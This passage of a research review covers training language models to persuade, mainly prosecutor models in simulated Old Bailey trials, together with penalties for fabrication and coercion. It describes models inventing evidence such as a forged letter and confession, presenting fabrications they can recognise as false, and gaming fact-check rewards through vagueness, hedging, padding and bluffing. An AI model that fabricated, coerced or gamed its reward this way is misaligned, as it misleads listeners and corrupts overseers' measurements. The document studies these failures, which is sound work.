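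Most of these results count misaligned strategies, a wider category than false claims. The auditor, a language model, looks for 42 persuasion strategies and classes 11 of them as misaligned. Four of the 11 distort the facts: false information (invented evidence), misrepresentation of real evidence, false promises and rumours. The other seven are coercive, and include threats, telling the juror what to believe, speaking as if on behalf of the court, and misstating the burden of proof.

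### Rules and clean examples before training

The easiest remedy is to change the model's instructions or starting point without changing the reward. Wei and colleagues compared four configurations. One used the standard prompt, which contains a one-line request for honesty. Another used a longer "full guidance" prompt that defined all 42 strategies, permitted 31 and forbade the 11 misaligned ones.

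The last two configurations used the longer prompt and also fine-tuned the model on clean games, in which the auditor had found no misaligned strategy. The model itself wrote these games in one configuration (self-distillation), and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini wrote them in the other. To collect the games, the researchers had each of these two teachers argue 200 cases set aside from the 1,121 training cases. Filtering left 614 clean games per teacher, and the model trained on these for two passes.

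The table shows how much misaligned strategies per game fell before any reinforcement learning, presumably compared with the standard prompt.

| Starting configuration | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full guidance prompt | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own clean games | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | −45.1% | −16.4% |

The researchers then trained all four configurations for 100 steps on the other 921 cases, with the belief shift as the outcome reward. The models quickly went back to misaligned strategies. Those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat less misaligned than the standard-prompt models at the same step, but they also got worse.

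This happens because the reward is unchanged. An invented confession that moves the juror further still scores higher, regardless of the prompt. Clean examples change where training starts, but the reward still pushes the model in the same direction.

One game shows how little the written rules came to matter. A horse-dealer, Samuel Harvey, stood trial for assaulting an attorney, James Tawney, who had sued him four times. Before its last argument, with the juror's probability of guilt at 0.32, Qwen3-4B listed the forbidden strategies it would avoid, including false claims. It then quoted a letter that appears nowhere in the evidence, dated it two days before the assault, and told the juror that the original estate records confirmed it. The argument treats the letter as a threat Harvey made, but the quoted text threatens Harvey.

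A developer who checks a prompt's rules on the untrained model will therefore overestimate how well they work after persuasion training.

### A charge for each type of strategy

The second remedy changes the reward itself. For a game $\tau$, it is

$$r(\tau) = \mu_3(\tau) - \mu_0 + 0.1\, r_f(\tau) - 0.3 \sum_{k=1}^{11} x_k(\tau)$$

The first three terms are the belief shift and the small format score from the outcome-only reward. In the last term, $x_k$ is 1 if the auditor finds misaligned strategy $k$ anywhere in the game and 0 otherwise. Each type of strategy the auditor finds therefore lowers the reward by 0.3, however often the model uses it.

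Take two invented games, leaving out the format score because it would be the same for both.

| Game | Belief shift | Misaligned strategies | Outcome-only reward | Reward with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.86 | 4 | 0.86 | −0.34 |
| Clean | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The penalty reverses the order. A misaligned strategy now raises the reward only if it adds more than 0.3 to the belief shift. With the stubborn juror, whose belief can shift by at most 0.9, no game with two or more misaligned strategies can score higher than the clean game in the table. A very persuasive game with one still can.

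Wei and colleagues trained with this reward for 200 steps, always with the full guidance prompt. The last column of the table is an estimate, explained below.

| Model and starting point | Misaligned strategies | Belief shift | Estimated final belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no clean examples | −56.7% | +27.3% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, no clean examples | −55.3% | +26.0% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −72.1% | +31.0% | 0.64 |
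| Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −60.5% | +48.5% | 0.55 |

The researchers plot the absolute values, but in the text they give only percentages and don't name the baseline. The gains in belief shift can't be relative to the outcome-only models, which had reached 0.86, because a 27% gain would then exceed the maximum of 0.9. The estimates assume the baseline is the untrained model, whose shift was 0.49 for Qwen3-4B and 0.37 for Qwen3-8B. If the baseline is instead each run's own starting point, the final values will differ somewhat.

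On these estimates, the penalised models gained only a fifth to two fifths as much persuasiveness as models trained on outcomes alone, even though they trained for twice as many steps. Every penalised model still became more persuasive than it had been before training, and used fewer misaligned strategies. The untrained models were therefore not on the Pareto frontier between persuasiveness and avoiding misaligned strategies.

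The size of the fall in misconduct also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the untrained model, Qwen3-4B without clean examples ended with 43% as many misaligned strategies as it started with. If the baseline is the outcome-only model, the fall from the untrained level is at most about 46%, because outcome-only training had raised the count by more than a quarter.

Training on clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini helped when false claims were penalised, although the benefit had worn off under the outcome-only reward. This is probably because GRPO can reinforce a clean and persuasive argument only if the model sometimes writes one, and copying a stronger model makes that more likely. Self-distillation didn't teach the model to write anything it couldn't already, and the self-distilled models ended up about where the undistilled ones did. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment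 isolated it, and GPT-5.4-mini's games may have contained better arguments.

With those examples and the charge, the two small models reached combinations of persuasion and misconduct comparable to those of GPT-5.4-mini and the larger GPT-5.5 playing the same prosecutor. The same pattern appeared with a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and with the original models when the researchers replaced the juror with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from a different company. The charge again reduced misaligned strategies, coercive ones most of all, on the house-showing and nutrition tasks, which the models had not trained on.

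In the trial over the sailor's stolen clothes, the outcome-only model had invented a handwritten confession and a surveillance video. Qwen3-4B trained with the penalty for false claims used evidence from the case file instead. It wrote that a constable had found the clothes under a bed in a back room, and that both accused men had denied seeing the bag and denied that the back room existed. The juror's probability of guilt rose from 0.1 to 0.35 after the first argument and to 0.82 after the second.

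These two arguments were far more honest than the earlier ones, but they were still one-sided. They left out Mrs Ackerman's testimony that she had carried the bag into the front room herself and put it on her bed. The prosecutor also told the juror that the locked back room had no innocent explanation, though the key was on the outside of the door, where other people in the house could have used it. The reward doesn't penalise unjustified conclusions or omissions.

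### What the charge leaves out

Wei and colleagues plot a frontier that combines coercion with falsehood, so it doesn't show how persuasion trades off against factual accuracy. Most of the drop in misaligned strategies was in coercive ones, and distortive ones were harder to remove.

The flat penalty may be one cause. The first invented fact in a game incurs the 0.3 penalty for false information, and further inventions add nothing to it. A third game with ten fabrications, no other misaligned strategy and a belief shift of 0.85 would earn 0.55, more than the 0.50 earned by the clean game in the earlier example.

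A flat penalty also gives the model little reason to reduce fabrication gradually. Suppose an argument contains 30 specific claims, each with a 20% chance of being invented. The game then has six fabrications on average and is almost always penalised. If the model cuts the chance to 5%, it averages only 1.5 fabrications per game, but 79% of its games still contain at least one. Removing three quarters of its fabrications therefore raises its average reward by only about 0.06. This large improvement would also look small in the published comparison, which counts distortive strategies per game.

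Penalising each fabricated claim would fix this problem but create another. The table compares the flat penalty with a hypothetical penalty of 0.05 per claim.

| Fabricated claims in a game | Flat charge | Charge per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

When the penalty is a flat amount per false claim, a single well-chosen fabrication can still increase the reward. A forged confession that raises the juror's belief by 0.4 would far outweigh a 0.05 penalty. A fixed penalty for the first fabrication plus a smaller one for each further false claim would discourage both single and repeated fabrications, but Wei and colleagues tested only the flat penalty, so the effect of the combined one is a guess.

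Other causes are just as plausible. A prosecutor can usually drop a line such as "I urge you to update your belief" and keep the rest of the argument. Invented evidence is harder to drop because it supplies the decisive proof that the stubborn juror is instructed to wait for. The model also fails to recognise some of its fabrications, and misrepresentation can result from careless wording.

The reward depends only on whether the auditor finds any invented evidence, but the auditor's records could support a better measure. When the auditor searches for false information, it also lists the numbered pieces of genuine evidence the prosecutor relied on. Dividing the number of genuine items by the total number of genuine and invented items would give something close to factual precision.

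That list is also conservative. The auditor is instructed to leave a claim off when in doubt, and to exempt statements about what is missing, such as "no witness saw him elsewhere", even if they are wrong. A model trained with the penalty can therefore still mislead without being penalised. Several of the 31 permitted strategies are hardly fair ways to argue, such as time pressure, appeals to guilt or fear, and telling people what they already believe.

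The same auditor sets the penalty during training and counts the strategies afterwards. If the model learns wording that the auditor overlooks, its reward rises and its measured misconduct falls, although its conduct hasn't improved. The human check gives some protection against this, because two of the four models whose games the annotators reviewed had trained with the penalty for 100 steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect), was 0.81.

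The annotators' 95% agreement with the auditor overstates the auditor's reliability, however. The figure covers 330 verdicts, from 11 strategies in each of 30 games, and many were easy because the model hardly ever uses strategies such as false promises. For the six most common strategies, agreement was 91% and kappa was 0.78, so nearly all of the disagreements, about 16, concern the strategies the model uses most. The annotators also saw the auditor's verdicts before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement. The final models were trained for another 100 steps after the ones the annotators checked.

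The same model served as auditor and juror, so the prosecutors may have learned to exploit its quirks. The test with DeepSeek as juror makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Neither juror could check the evidence, so honesty may reduce persuasiveness less with people who can check it, although nobody has measured this.

The researchers used only one penalty for false claims, 0.3, so the points on their frontier differ only in starting model and length of training. A penalty of 0.1 or 0.6 might have produced combinations of persuasiveness and accuracy that none of their runs reached.

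### Recognising a fabrication without avoiding it

The third remedy was based on the finding that models became worse at recognising their own fabrications during training. If a prosecutor invents evidence because it can't tell invented evidence from real evidence, teaching it the difference should help.

Wei and colleagues built a training set of four kinds of statement, with 481 of each. The false ones were either fabrications from earlier games or real evidence in which GPT-5.4-mini had changed one checkable detail. The true ones were real evidence and paraphrases of it. The fabrications averaged about 10 words and the real evidence about 33, so they included the altered and paraphrased statements to keep a model from scoring well by calling every short statement false.

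During persuasion training, the model also had to label these statements while in the prosecutor's role. The combined training loss was

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) + \lambda_{\text{aux}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(l \mid c, e)\right]$$

where $c$ is the conversation so far, $e$ is the statement and $l$ is its correct label. The researchers kept adjusting $\lambda_{\text{aux}}$ so that the labelling task changed the parameters a quarter as strongly as the persuasion reward did. The persuasion reward was the outcome-only one, with no charge for misconduct.

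With the extra task, detection became nearly perfect, but the number of misaligned strategies per game stayed almost the same as in models trained for 100 steps without it. Training with the penalty reduced misconduct but didn't significantly improve detection.

The formula helps explain why the model's accuracy in labelling statements diverged from its truthfulness in writing them. The added term raises the probability of a correct label when somebody asks about a statement. The probability that the model writes a fabricated statement depends on the persuasion reward, which still favoured whatever persuaded the juror. The training did not connect the two, for example by having the model check its draft and remove statements it had labelled false.

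This is evidence against the idea that the model fabricated mainly because it couldn't recognise fabrications. A model that can identify an invented note when asked but presents one anyway fits the researchers' definition of deception better than their definition of hallucination. By those definitions, the extra training may have turned some of the model's errors into deception.

Two features of the experiment limit that conclusion. Wei and colleagues describe a test set that again contained only fabrications, 200 of them, so a model could have scored perfectly by calling everything false. The balanced training set makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Counting strategies per game would also miss a fall from six fabrications to three, because the game would still count as using false information.

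### Charging for the listener's false beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues penalised the listener's false beliefs instead of the model's strategies, using a measure they call belief misalignment. In the house-showing task, the truth $\phi$ is a list of five yes-or-no facts: whether the house is big, whether it has a garage, a basement and a backyard, and whether the neighbourhood is quiet. A language model estimates what the buyer believes about each fact before the conversation ($b_0$) and after it ($b_n$). The measure is

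$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of messages the seller sends and each $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ counts the facts that the buyer has wrong.

In one example from Abdulhai and colleagues, the buyer starts by assuming that the house has all five features, but it has only three. After three honest messages the buyer is right about everything, so the score is $(0 - 2)/3$, or about −0.67. A seller who misleads gets a positive score. They rescale the results to run from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more deception.

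In another example, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the sales agent praises its "responsive panel" without answering. The customer ends up with false beliefs about three of the laptop's five features, although a language model that judged each of the agent's replies separately found none of them deceptive.

Human judgements support belief misalignment as a measure of deception. Twenty annotators rated 60 conversations for deception, and their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.67 with the share of messages that a judge model labelled deceptive, and 0.61 with the share it labelled false. The correlation was 0.74 for a measure of how far the listener's beliefs moved, whether towards or away from the truth, so checking beliefs against the truth gives only a modest advantage on a sample of this size.

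The formula has gaps as a training reward. It divides by the number of messages, so a seller who misleads a buyer about two facts scores 1.0 if this takes two messages and 0.25 if it takes eight. A model could lower its penalty by talking for longer. The formula also counts only changes in belief, so a seller gets no penalty for saying nothing when the buyer already assumes, wrongly, that the neighbourhood is quiet. And it needs a complete list of the relevant facts, which is possible for a house with five features but not for a debate about tax policy.

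To reduce deception, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 9,700 dialogue pairs from the house-showing task and tested it on 2,400 others. They tried several methods, including Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from examples labelled as good or bad, and REINFORCE, which is a form of reinforcement learning, like PPO. The table shows the main results. The task reward scores how well the conversation turned out for the seller.

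| Method | What it rewarded | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned instruction-following model | – | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, filtered data | – | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO | Task only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO | Low deception only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO | Both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE | Low deception only | 0.41 | 0.20 |
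| PPO | Low deception only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The abstract reports a 77.6% reduction in deception, which is the fall from 0.49 to 0.11 in the last row. The researchers say this did not significantly reduce task performance, but the task reward fell from 0.53 to 0.40, about a quarter. They cite no statistical test, and the ± figures in their table are standard deviations, which describe the spread between conversations rather than the uncertainty of the average. With a few hundred test conversations or more, a fall of 0.13 would be far too large to be due to chance.

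KTO trained on the task reward alone also ended at 0.40, below the model it started from. Something about the training hurt performance whether or not the reward penalised deception, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the fall came from the penalty.

Only the KTO run marked "both" combined the two goals, and Abdulhai and colleagues don't state the weights. It was about as honest as the run that targeted deception alone and scored about the same on the task. This is weak evidence that the goals don't conflict, because KTO couldn't improve the task reward even when that was the only goal, so it was unlikely to reveal a conflict.

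Supervised fine-tuning on filtered data, the simplest method, did surprisingly well. It kept nearly all of the task reward and halved belief misalignment, beating the combined KTO run on both measures. PPO produced less deception but a lower task reward. As in the trials, starting from good examples made a better trade-off possible, but here clean examples also worked well on their own, probably because no persuasion reward weakened their effect afterwards.

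It is also unclear what the task reward measures. The reward averaged 0.53 across the house-showing conversations that the researchers generated, but only 19% of them ended in agreement. It can't simply be the rate at which buyers agreed to visit, so it may not measure persuasion reliably.

Abdulhai and colleagues also prompted eight models to lie about the house. Compared with the ordinary prompt, this lowered measured deception in four models, left it unchanged in one and raised it in three. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 instruction model, it fell from 0.68 to 0.47, while telling the same model to be truthful raised it to 0.75. The researchers suggest that safety training overrode the instruction to lie and that truthful models overcompensated with disclaimers. Another possibility is that the measure is noisy, or that it partly reflects how the simulated buyer read a message. Such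 errors would affect both training and evaluation, because the measure was used as the training reward and as the test of success.

### Persuasion and faithfulness in advertising

Commercial writing is a natural place to look for joint training, because sellers want copy that attracts customers without making false promises. In Wang and colleagues' advertising model for Baidu, a quality reward could greatly reduce predicted conversion. The other examples mostly describe how to build such a system and give less detail on how much persuasiveness is lost by requiring accuracy.

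Zeng and colleagues compared their hotel price negotiator with the same kind of model trained by ordinary GRPO. Three experts rated 30 real conversations and gave the new model an average of 4.63, 0.33 higher than the GRPO model. Twenty of the 30 conversations contained at least one excellent reply, compared with 13 for the GRPO model. The experts also reviewed 45 examples of bad behaviour that the researchers had collected and judged that the new model fixed 42 of them, 34 cleanly. The model's rules forbid over-promising and hallucination, but the published figures don't separate these from faults of tone or procedure. Results on known bad cases also give little evidence of how often the model makes new false claims.

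*Generating Attractive and Authentic Copywriting from Customer Reviews* (2024) comes closer to a joint reward for persuasion and accuracy. It uses PPO with three rewards to train a model to write product copy from customer reviews. An "allure" reward predicts how often copy would win a comparison for attractiveness, based on judgements by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A "veracity" reward comes from a model of entailment, which predicts whether one text follows from another. The third rewards informative copy, which should discourage the model from achieving accuracy by saying very little.

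The veracity reward can only keep the copy faithful to its source. If a reviewer wrongly says that a kettle boils in a minute, copy that repeats the claim passes. The veracity score is also a raw model output with no fixed range, while a win rate lies between 0 and 1. Their relative weight depends on how the developer scales them, as with the belief shift and factual precision in the earlier example.

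*Towards Faithful Industrial RAG* (2026) puts a stronger emphasis on accuracy. It uses GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions about advertising from retrieved documents. The reward is the sum of four terms, with weights chosen after preliminary experiments. Safety and hallucination each have a weight of 2, and the other two terms, one of which is for advertising style, each have a weight of 1. No term measures whether a reader is persuaded, so the model has much less incentive to invent claims than the Old Bailey prosecutor did.

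*HARPO* (2026) pairs faithfulness with creative writing and uses one small model, based on Qwen3-4B, to judge both. The judge learned to detect hallucinations from question-answering and summarisation examples, and to judge writing from a separate set of prompts. Persuasion training could also use a single judge, which takes little compute to run. But if the writing model finds a style that the judge scores highly, the same style might also make the judge miss more false claims, and the two rewards would then fail together. Separate judges, preferably built on different models, would reduce that risk.

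The AI Realtor system in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) writes property listings in steps instead of depending on a combined reward. It processes the facts about a house, selects the features to highlight, and then writes the text. The developers built a dataset from Zillow (an American property website) and an experimental site that imitates a house search and asks buyers what they want. This approach ties the writing to known facts, much like the case file in the trials, and measures persuasion with people. The selection step still decides what the buyer learns, since a listing can be accurate about every feature it mentions and omit the ones that would put the buyer off.

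## Vague and unverifiable claims as a way around the factuality reward

The penalty in the Old Bailey trials covered 11 strategies, but vagueness was not one of them. A prosecutor model lost 0.3 for inventing a letter but nothing for telling the juror that the circumstances spoke for themselves. A claim-by-claim fact-checker leaves a similar gap because it skips vague statements. A model penalized for false claims can raise its score by limiting itself to claims it is likely to get right, or by wording its guesses so loosely that hardly any fact could contradict them.

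### When a vague claim beats a precise one

Suppose a model is arguing for ending the private schools' VAT break and has a figure in mind for the revenue. Stating the figure adds 0.10 to the persuasion reward, and the checker charges 0.15 if the figure is false. The model could instead write that the change would raise "a substantial sum". That adds only 0.07, but the checker never charges for it. If the figure is true with probability $p$, stating it is worth on average

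$$0.10 - 0.15\,(1 - p)$$

This is more than 0.07 only when $p$ is above 0.8, so the vague version scores higher whenever the model's confidence is below 80%. The last column of the table shows the result if the developer also applies a 0.05 penalty for vagueness.

| Chance that the figure is true | Precise figure | Vague version | Vague version with a charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
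| 60% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

With the penalty on vague claims, a model that is 60% sure of a precise figure again does better to state it. But the model knows no more than it did before, so 40% of the figures it now states at that level of certainty will be false. The model now states a figure whenever it is more than about 47% sure, so the penalty replaces vague claims with a mixture of true and false ones.

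If a precise claim adds $g$ to persuasion, a vague one adds $v$, the charge for a false claim is $c$ and the charge for vagueness is $u$, the break-even certainty is

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{g - v + u}{c}$$

Raising only $c$, the penalty for a false claim, makes vagueness more attractive. If a developer quadruples $c$ to 0.60, the confidence the model needs before it does better by stating a figure rises from 80% to 95%. Raising the penalties for both vagueness and false claims works better. With penalties of 0.05 for vagueness and 0.20 for a false claim, the model states a figure only when it is more than 60% sure.

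The gap between $g$ and $v$ depends on the audience. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompting strategies, and the instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence increased persuasion the most, so a persuader probably loses something by being vague. That experiment compared whole prompts, though, and nobody has measured how much less persuasive a claim becomes when a model makes it vaguer. If the vague version added only 0.04 in the example, the break-even point would fall to 60% even without a penalty for vagueness.

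### Forms of vague and unverifiable claim

Claims can escape a checker in several ways, and some of them are perfectly honest.

| Form | Example | When it is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "The change might raise a billion pounds." | The model is unsure, and the hedge is as strong as the doubt |
| Loose quantity | "It would raise a substantial sum." | The model knows only the rough size, or the size hardly matters |
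| Unnamed authority | "Experts widely agree that it would help." | The experts exist and the model can name them on request |
| Prediction | "Most private schools will adapt within a few years." | The model presents it as a forecast and gives its grounds |
| Value claim | "It's only fair that private schools pay VAT." | Nearly always |
| Private anecdote | "A teacher told me she buys her pupils' exercise books." | The story has a real source, or the model labels it as an illustration |
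| Fact outside the checker's sources | "The council's minutes record forty extra applications." | The fact is true and the model has good grounds for it |

No evidence could settle whether taxing school fees is fair, but a model that avoided value claims could hardly argue about politics at all. "Experts widely agree" is far less defensible, because it relies on the credibility of people the reader can't look up, and a model that knows who they are loses little by naming them. "A teacher told me" is false if no teacher did, even though no checker could show it.

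A hedge is honest when it matches real uncertainty. If a model writes "probably" in front of a hundred claims and about 75 are true, readers can use the word to judge how likely each claim is. But when a model puts "might" in front of everything, including claims it has good reason to think false, the word only protects the model from the checker. Vague quantities are worse in one respect, because they hide both the number and how uncertain it is. A reader who sees "a substantial sum" may imagine more than the model would have claimed. A range such as "between half a billion and two billion pounds" is just as cautious, and a checker can test it.

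The wording alone therefore doesn't show whether a claim is evasive. The same "might" can be honest in one message and evasive in another, depending on the evidence available to the model. A uniform penalty for vagueness would penalize both uses.

### Training with one answer that nobody checks

The best evidence that language models drift towards unchecked answers comes from *Honesty Is a Race*, which does not study persuasion. In one task, a model judges whether a short Python program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a test can confirm, or answer "correct", which no number of tests can prove. The model receives a reward of $b$ for answering "correct", which is not checked, and $r$ for giving an input that exposes a bug.

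A model that bluffs by calling a buggy program "correct" always earns a reward $b$. If it finds a working input with probability $p$, the honest answer earns $pr$ on average. GRPO should therefore teach the model to bluff when $pr < b$ and to answer honestly when $pr > b$.

The VAT example has the same structure. Adding 0.05 to every reward doesn't affect training, because the group average rises by the same amount. The vague claim then always gets 0.12, while the precise one gets 0.15 if true and 0 if false. At 60% certainty, the ratio of the precise claim's expected reward to the vague claim's is 0.6 × 0.15 / 0.12, or 0.75, so training should drift toward vagueness. The penalty for vagueness lowers 0.12 to 0.07 and raises the ratio to 1.29.

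The rule held up fairly well in training across seven conditions: four versions of a logic task, two coding models and one set of grade-school maths problems. A run counted as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest answer in at most 20% of the cases where it could have bluffed. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Most runs with a ratio well below 1 did, and runs at the edge of the collapsing range ended with at most 3% honest answers.

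The maths condition comes closest to vagueness, because "I don't know" always earned 0, while a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer lost a set amount. The untrained model was right on about 70% of the training problems it answered, so "I don't know" is the better choice on average when the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 2.3. With a penalty of roughly 9, the trained model answered "I don't know" on at least 80% of the problems. With a penalty of roughly 3, it kept answering, although we would expect it to stop at any penalty above 2.3.

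The model kept answering because a real check let it improve. In the logic task, honest attempts succeeded 77% of the time at first and about 86% after 160 steps. At a ratio of 0.95, four runs first drifted towards bluffing and then recovered to between 68% and 85% honest. Four matching runs, in which the honest answer was rewarded at random with the same average at the start, all collapsed. The outcome therefore depends on whether the model improves before bluffing takes over, because a model that stops trying gets no more practice. A persuader with a fact-checker might likewise learn which figures it can rely on, provided that vague claims don't replace the figures first.

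Cases where a model's unchecked answer happens to be right also affect training. Rewarding the models for saying "correct" about correct programs made them more likely to say it about buggy ones, and in some runs honesty fell almost to zero before it recovered. Political argument is full of claims that ought to be imprecise, such as value judgements. Rewarding such claims might also make a persuader less precise about revenue figures, although nobody has tested this.

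Ten of the logic models that collapsed still seemed to represent the truth. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activity before training and then left unchanged, could tell the two kinds of problem apart. Given one problem of each kind, it ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. So a model that has become evasive hasn't necessarily lost the knowledge it leaves out.

Whether training favours vague messages also depends on the version of GRPO. These experiments only subtracted the group's average reward, whereas the common version also divides by the standard deviation. If seven of eight otherwise identical messages are vague and one gives a figure with a 60% chance of being true, the message with the figure gets slightly negative credit on average without the division. With the division, it gets +2.65 if the figure is true and −2.65 if it is false, an average of +0.53,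 so training favours giving the figure. If instead seven of the eight messages give figures, each right or wrong independently, the division gives the vague message positive credit, about +0.31 on average. The model would probably end up giving figures in some messages and staying vague in others.

The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results come from a single run. The bluffs were also plainly false, whereas a vague claim can be true.

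### Raising precision by saying less

A model can also raise its factual precision by adding claims that are obviously true. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to fill biographies with such claims, for example that a professional footballer plays in a league. They trained another version to repeat easy facts in different words.

| Biographies by Mistral-7B-Instruct | Usual factual precision | Precision after filtering out obvious and repeated claims |
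|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |

GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, reached 82.2% after the same training to state obvious facts. The researchers deliberately trained these models to exploit the score, so the result shows that the score can be exploited, but not that ordinary factuality training leads models to exploit it.

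A model could raise its precision by adding obvious true claims, even though they persuade nobody. A message with three true claims and two false ones has a precision of 60%. If the model adds five obvious truths, such as that private schools charge fees, precision rises to 80%, but the two false claims are still there. A reward that subtracts a penalty for each false claim doesn't have this weakness.

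Training can also make individual claims less specific. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) does this deliberately, by rewriting claims that the model is unsure of into more general ones. For example, a model unsure whether something happened in 1912 or 1913 might say "in the early 1910s". On the factual question sets SimpleQA and Natural Questions, accuracy rose as specificity fell, and a model could learn to make this adjustment itself. This vagueness is honest in question answering, but a model trained to persuade could use the same skill to avoid being penalized for false claims.

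*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of making long answers more accurate. The scores below are F1 at K, which combines precision and detail, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Trained to abstain | Trained with VeriScore as the reward | Selective answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 59.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 65.2 | 69.1 |
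| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 68.0 | 71.8 |

Training a model to withhold whole answers cut the combined score by a third to three fifths. In selective answering, the model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and bases its answer on the reliable steps. To create the training examples, Luo and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite existing answers, removing or toning down anything based on unreliable steps. The rewriting raised the VeriScore from 67.8% to 79.8% in a sample of 1,000 answers.

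VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, so making a doubtful claim vague enough affects the score in the same way as removing it. Some of the 12-point gain may therefore come from vaguer wording.

### The same incentive in people

People have similar reasons to be vague. Politicians may choose words with several possible meanings so that nobody can accuse them of an outright lie, and a doctor may describe a severe diagnosis more loosely than a mild one. *Hiding an inconvenient truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2011) studies this choice with a game in which two players decide in turn whether to contribute to a shared project. Only the leader, who moves first, knows whether the project's value is low, intermediate or high.

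At the intermediate value, the players do best together if both contribute, but each does better individually by holding back. If the players can't talk, both contribute when the value is high or intermediate. If they can talk, a leader who admits that the value is intermediate gives the other player a reason to hold back, so she would rather hide it. She could lie and say "high", or she could say "not low", which is true but doesn't reveal that the value is intermediate.

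A careful listener could infer what the vague message leaves out. A leader who knew that the value was high would have good reason to say so, so "not low" suggests that it is intermediate. Readers who reason this way would discount "a substantial sum", and $v$ in the formula would shrink. A developer could tell a simulated receiver to do the same. But the stubborn juror in the Old Bailey experiments also demanded specifics, and the prosecutors invented them. A receiver like that would help only if there were also a strong penalty for false claims.

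No persuasion-training experiment found so far measures whether a factuality reward makes a model vaguer, so the effect remains a prediction. Wei and colleagues came closest by penalising fabrication during persuasion training, but their main results count strategies and fabricated claims, not vagueness. The courtroom trials may also be a poor place to look for it. The prosecutor has the evidence in front of it, so a precise claim taken from the file is almost certainly true and a vague version has little advantage. Vagueness should be more common in political debate, where the model relies on memory and is often only moderately certain. It would show up as higher factual precision with lower information density.

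### Countermeasures and how they fail

A developer can treat as false every claim that the checker cannot confirm. This catches unnamed authorities and facts from outside the checker's sources, if the checker extracts them as claims. But it also penalizes true claims, because checkers such as VeriScore reject many claims that are supported. In the VAT example, suppose the checker wrongly rejects 20% of true figures. Even a figure the model is certain about is then worth only 0.10 − 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.07, the same as the vague version. With any higher error rate, the model would get the most reward by never giving a figure.

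The developer could instead reward specificity. The CORE filter weights each claim by how surprising it is, given obvious background statements such as "this person exists". It drops claims that these statements imply, and where one claim implies another, it keeps only one. The filter removed the advantage of obvious and repeated claims in every comparison with ordinary text, but it also lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues used it to evaluate finished text and warn that it may not stop every way of inflating the score.

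It is hard to judge which claims deserve credit. Amatya and colleagues used a language model to filter out irrelevant claims. Where their two annotators agreed, the filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. A similar filter for vague claims might well remove many legitimate claims.

Rewarding specific claims too heavily would cause the opposite problem. In the code task of *Honesty Is a Race*, both models judged about three quarters or more of correct programs to be correct before training. When the ratio $pr/b$ was 3, this fell to 45% for one model and 52% for the other, because the large reward for finding bugs led them to report bugs that weren't there. A persuader rewarded too heavily for exact figures might likewise give them when the honest answer is that nobody knows.

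A related idea is to require a certain number of claims, but a persuader could meet a fixed quota with safe facts about school numbers and leave its central claim vague. The detail term in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, $\lambda \log(1+t)$, is a softer version that rewards each additional supported claim less. The first adds $0.69\lambda$, the tenth about $0.10\lambda$ and the twentieth about $0.05\lambda$, so a persuader that already makes ten supported claims would gain little by making its central claim precise.

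Models could also state how confident they are and earn a reward for being right about it. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a reward of this kind for question answering, which subtracts a penalty for badly judged confidence from the reward for a correct answer. With the Brier score, a common choice of penalty, the reward is

$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

where $q$ is the stated confidence and $o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average if it says 60%, and only 0.20 if it says 100%. Honest confidence pays best.

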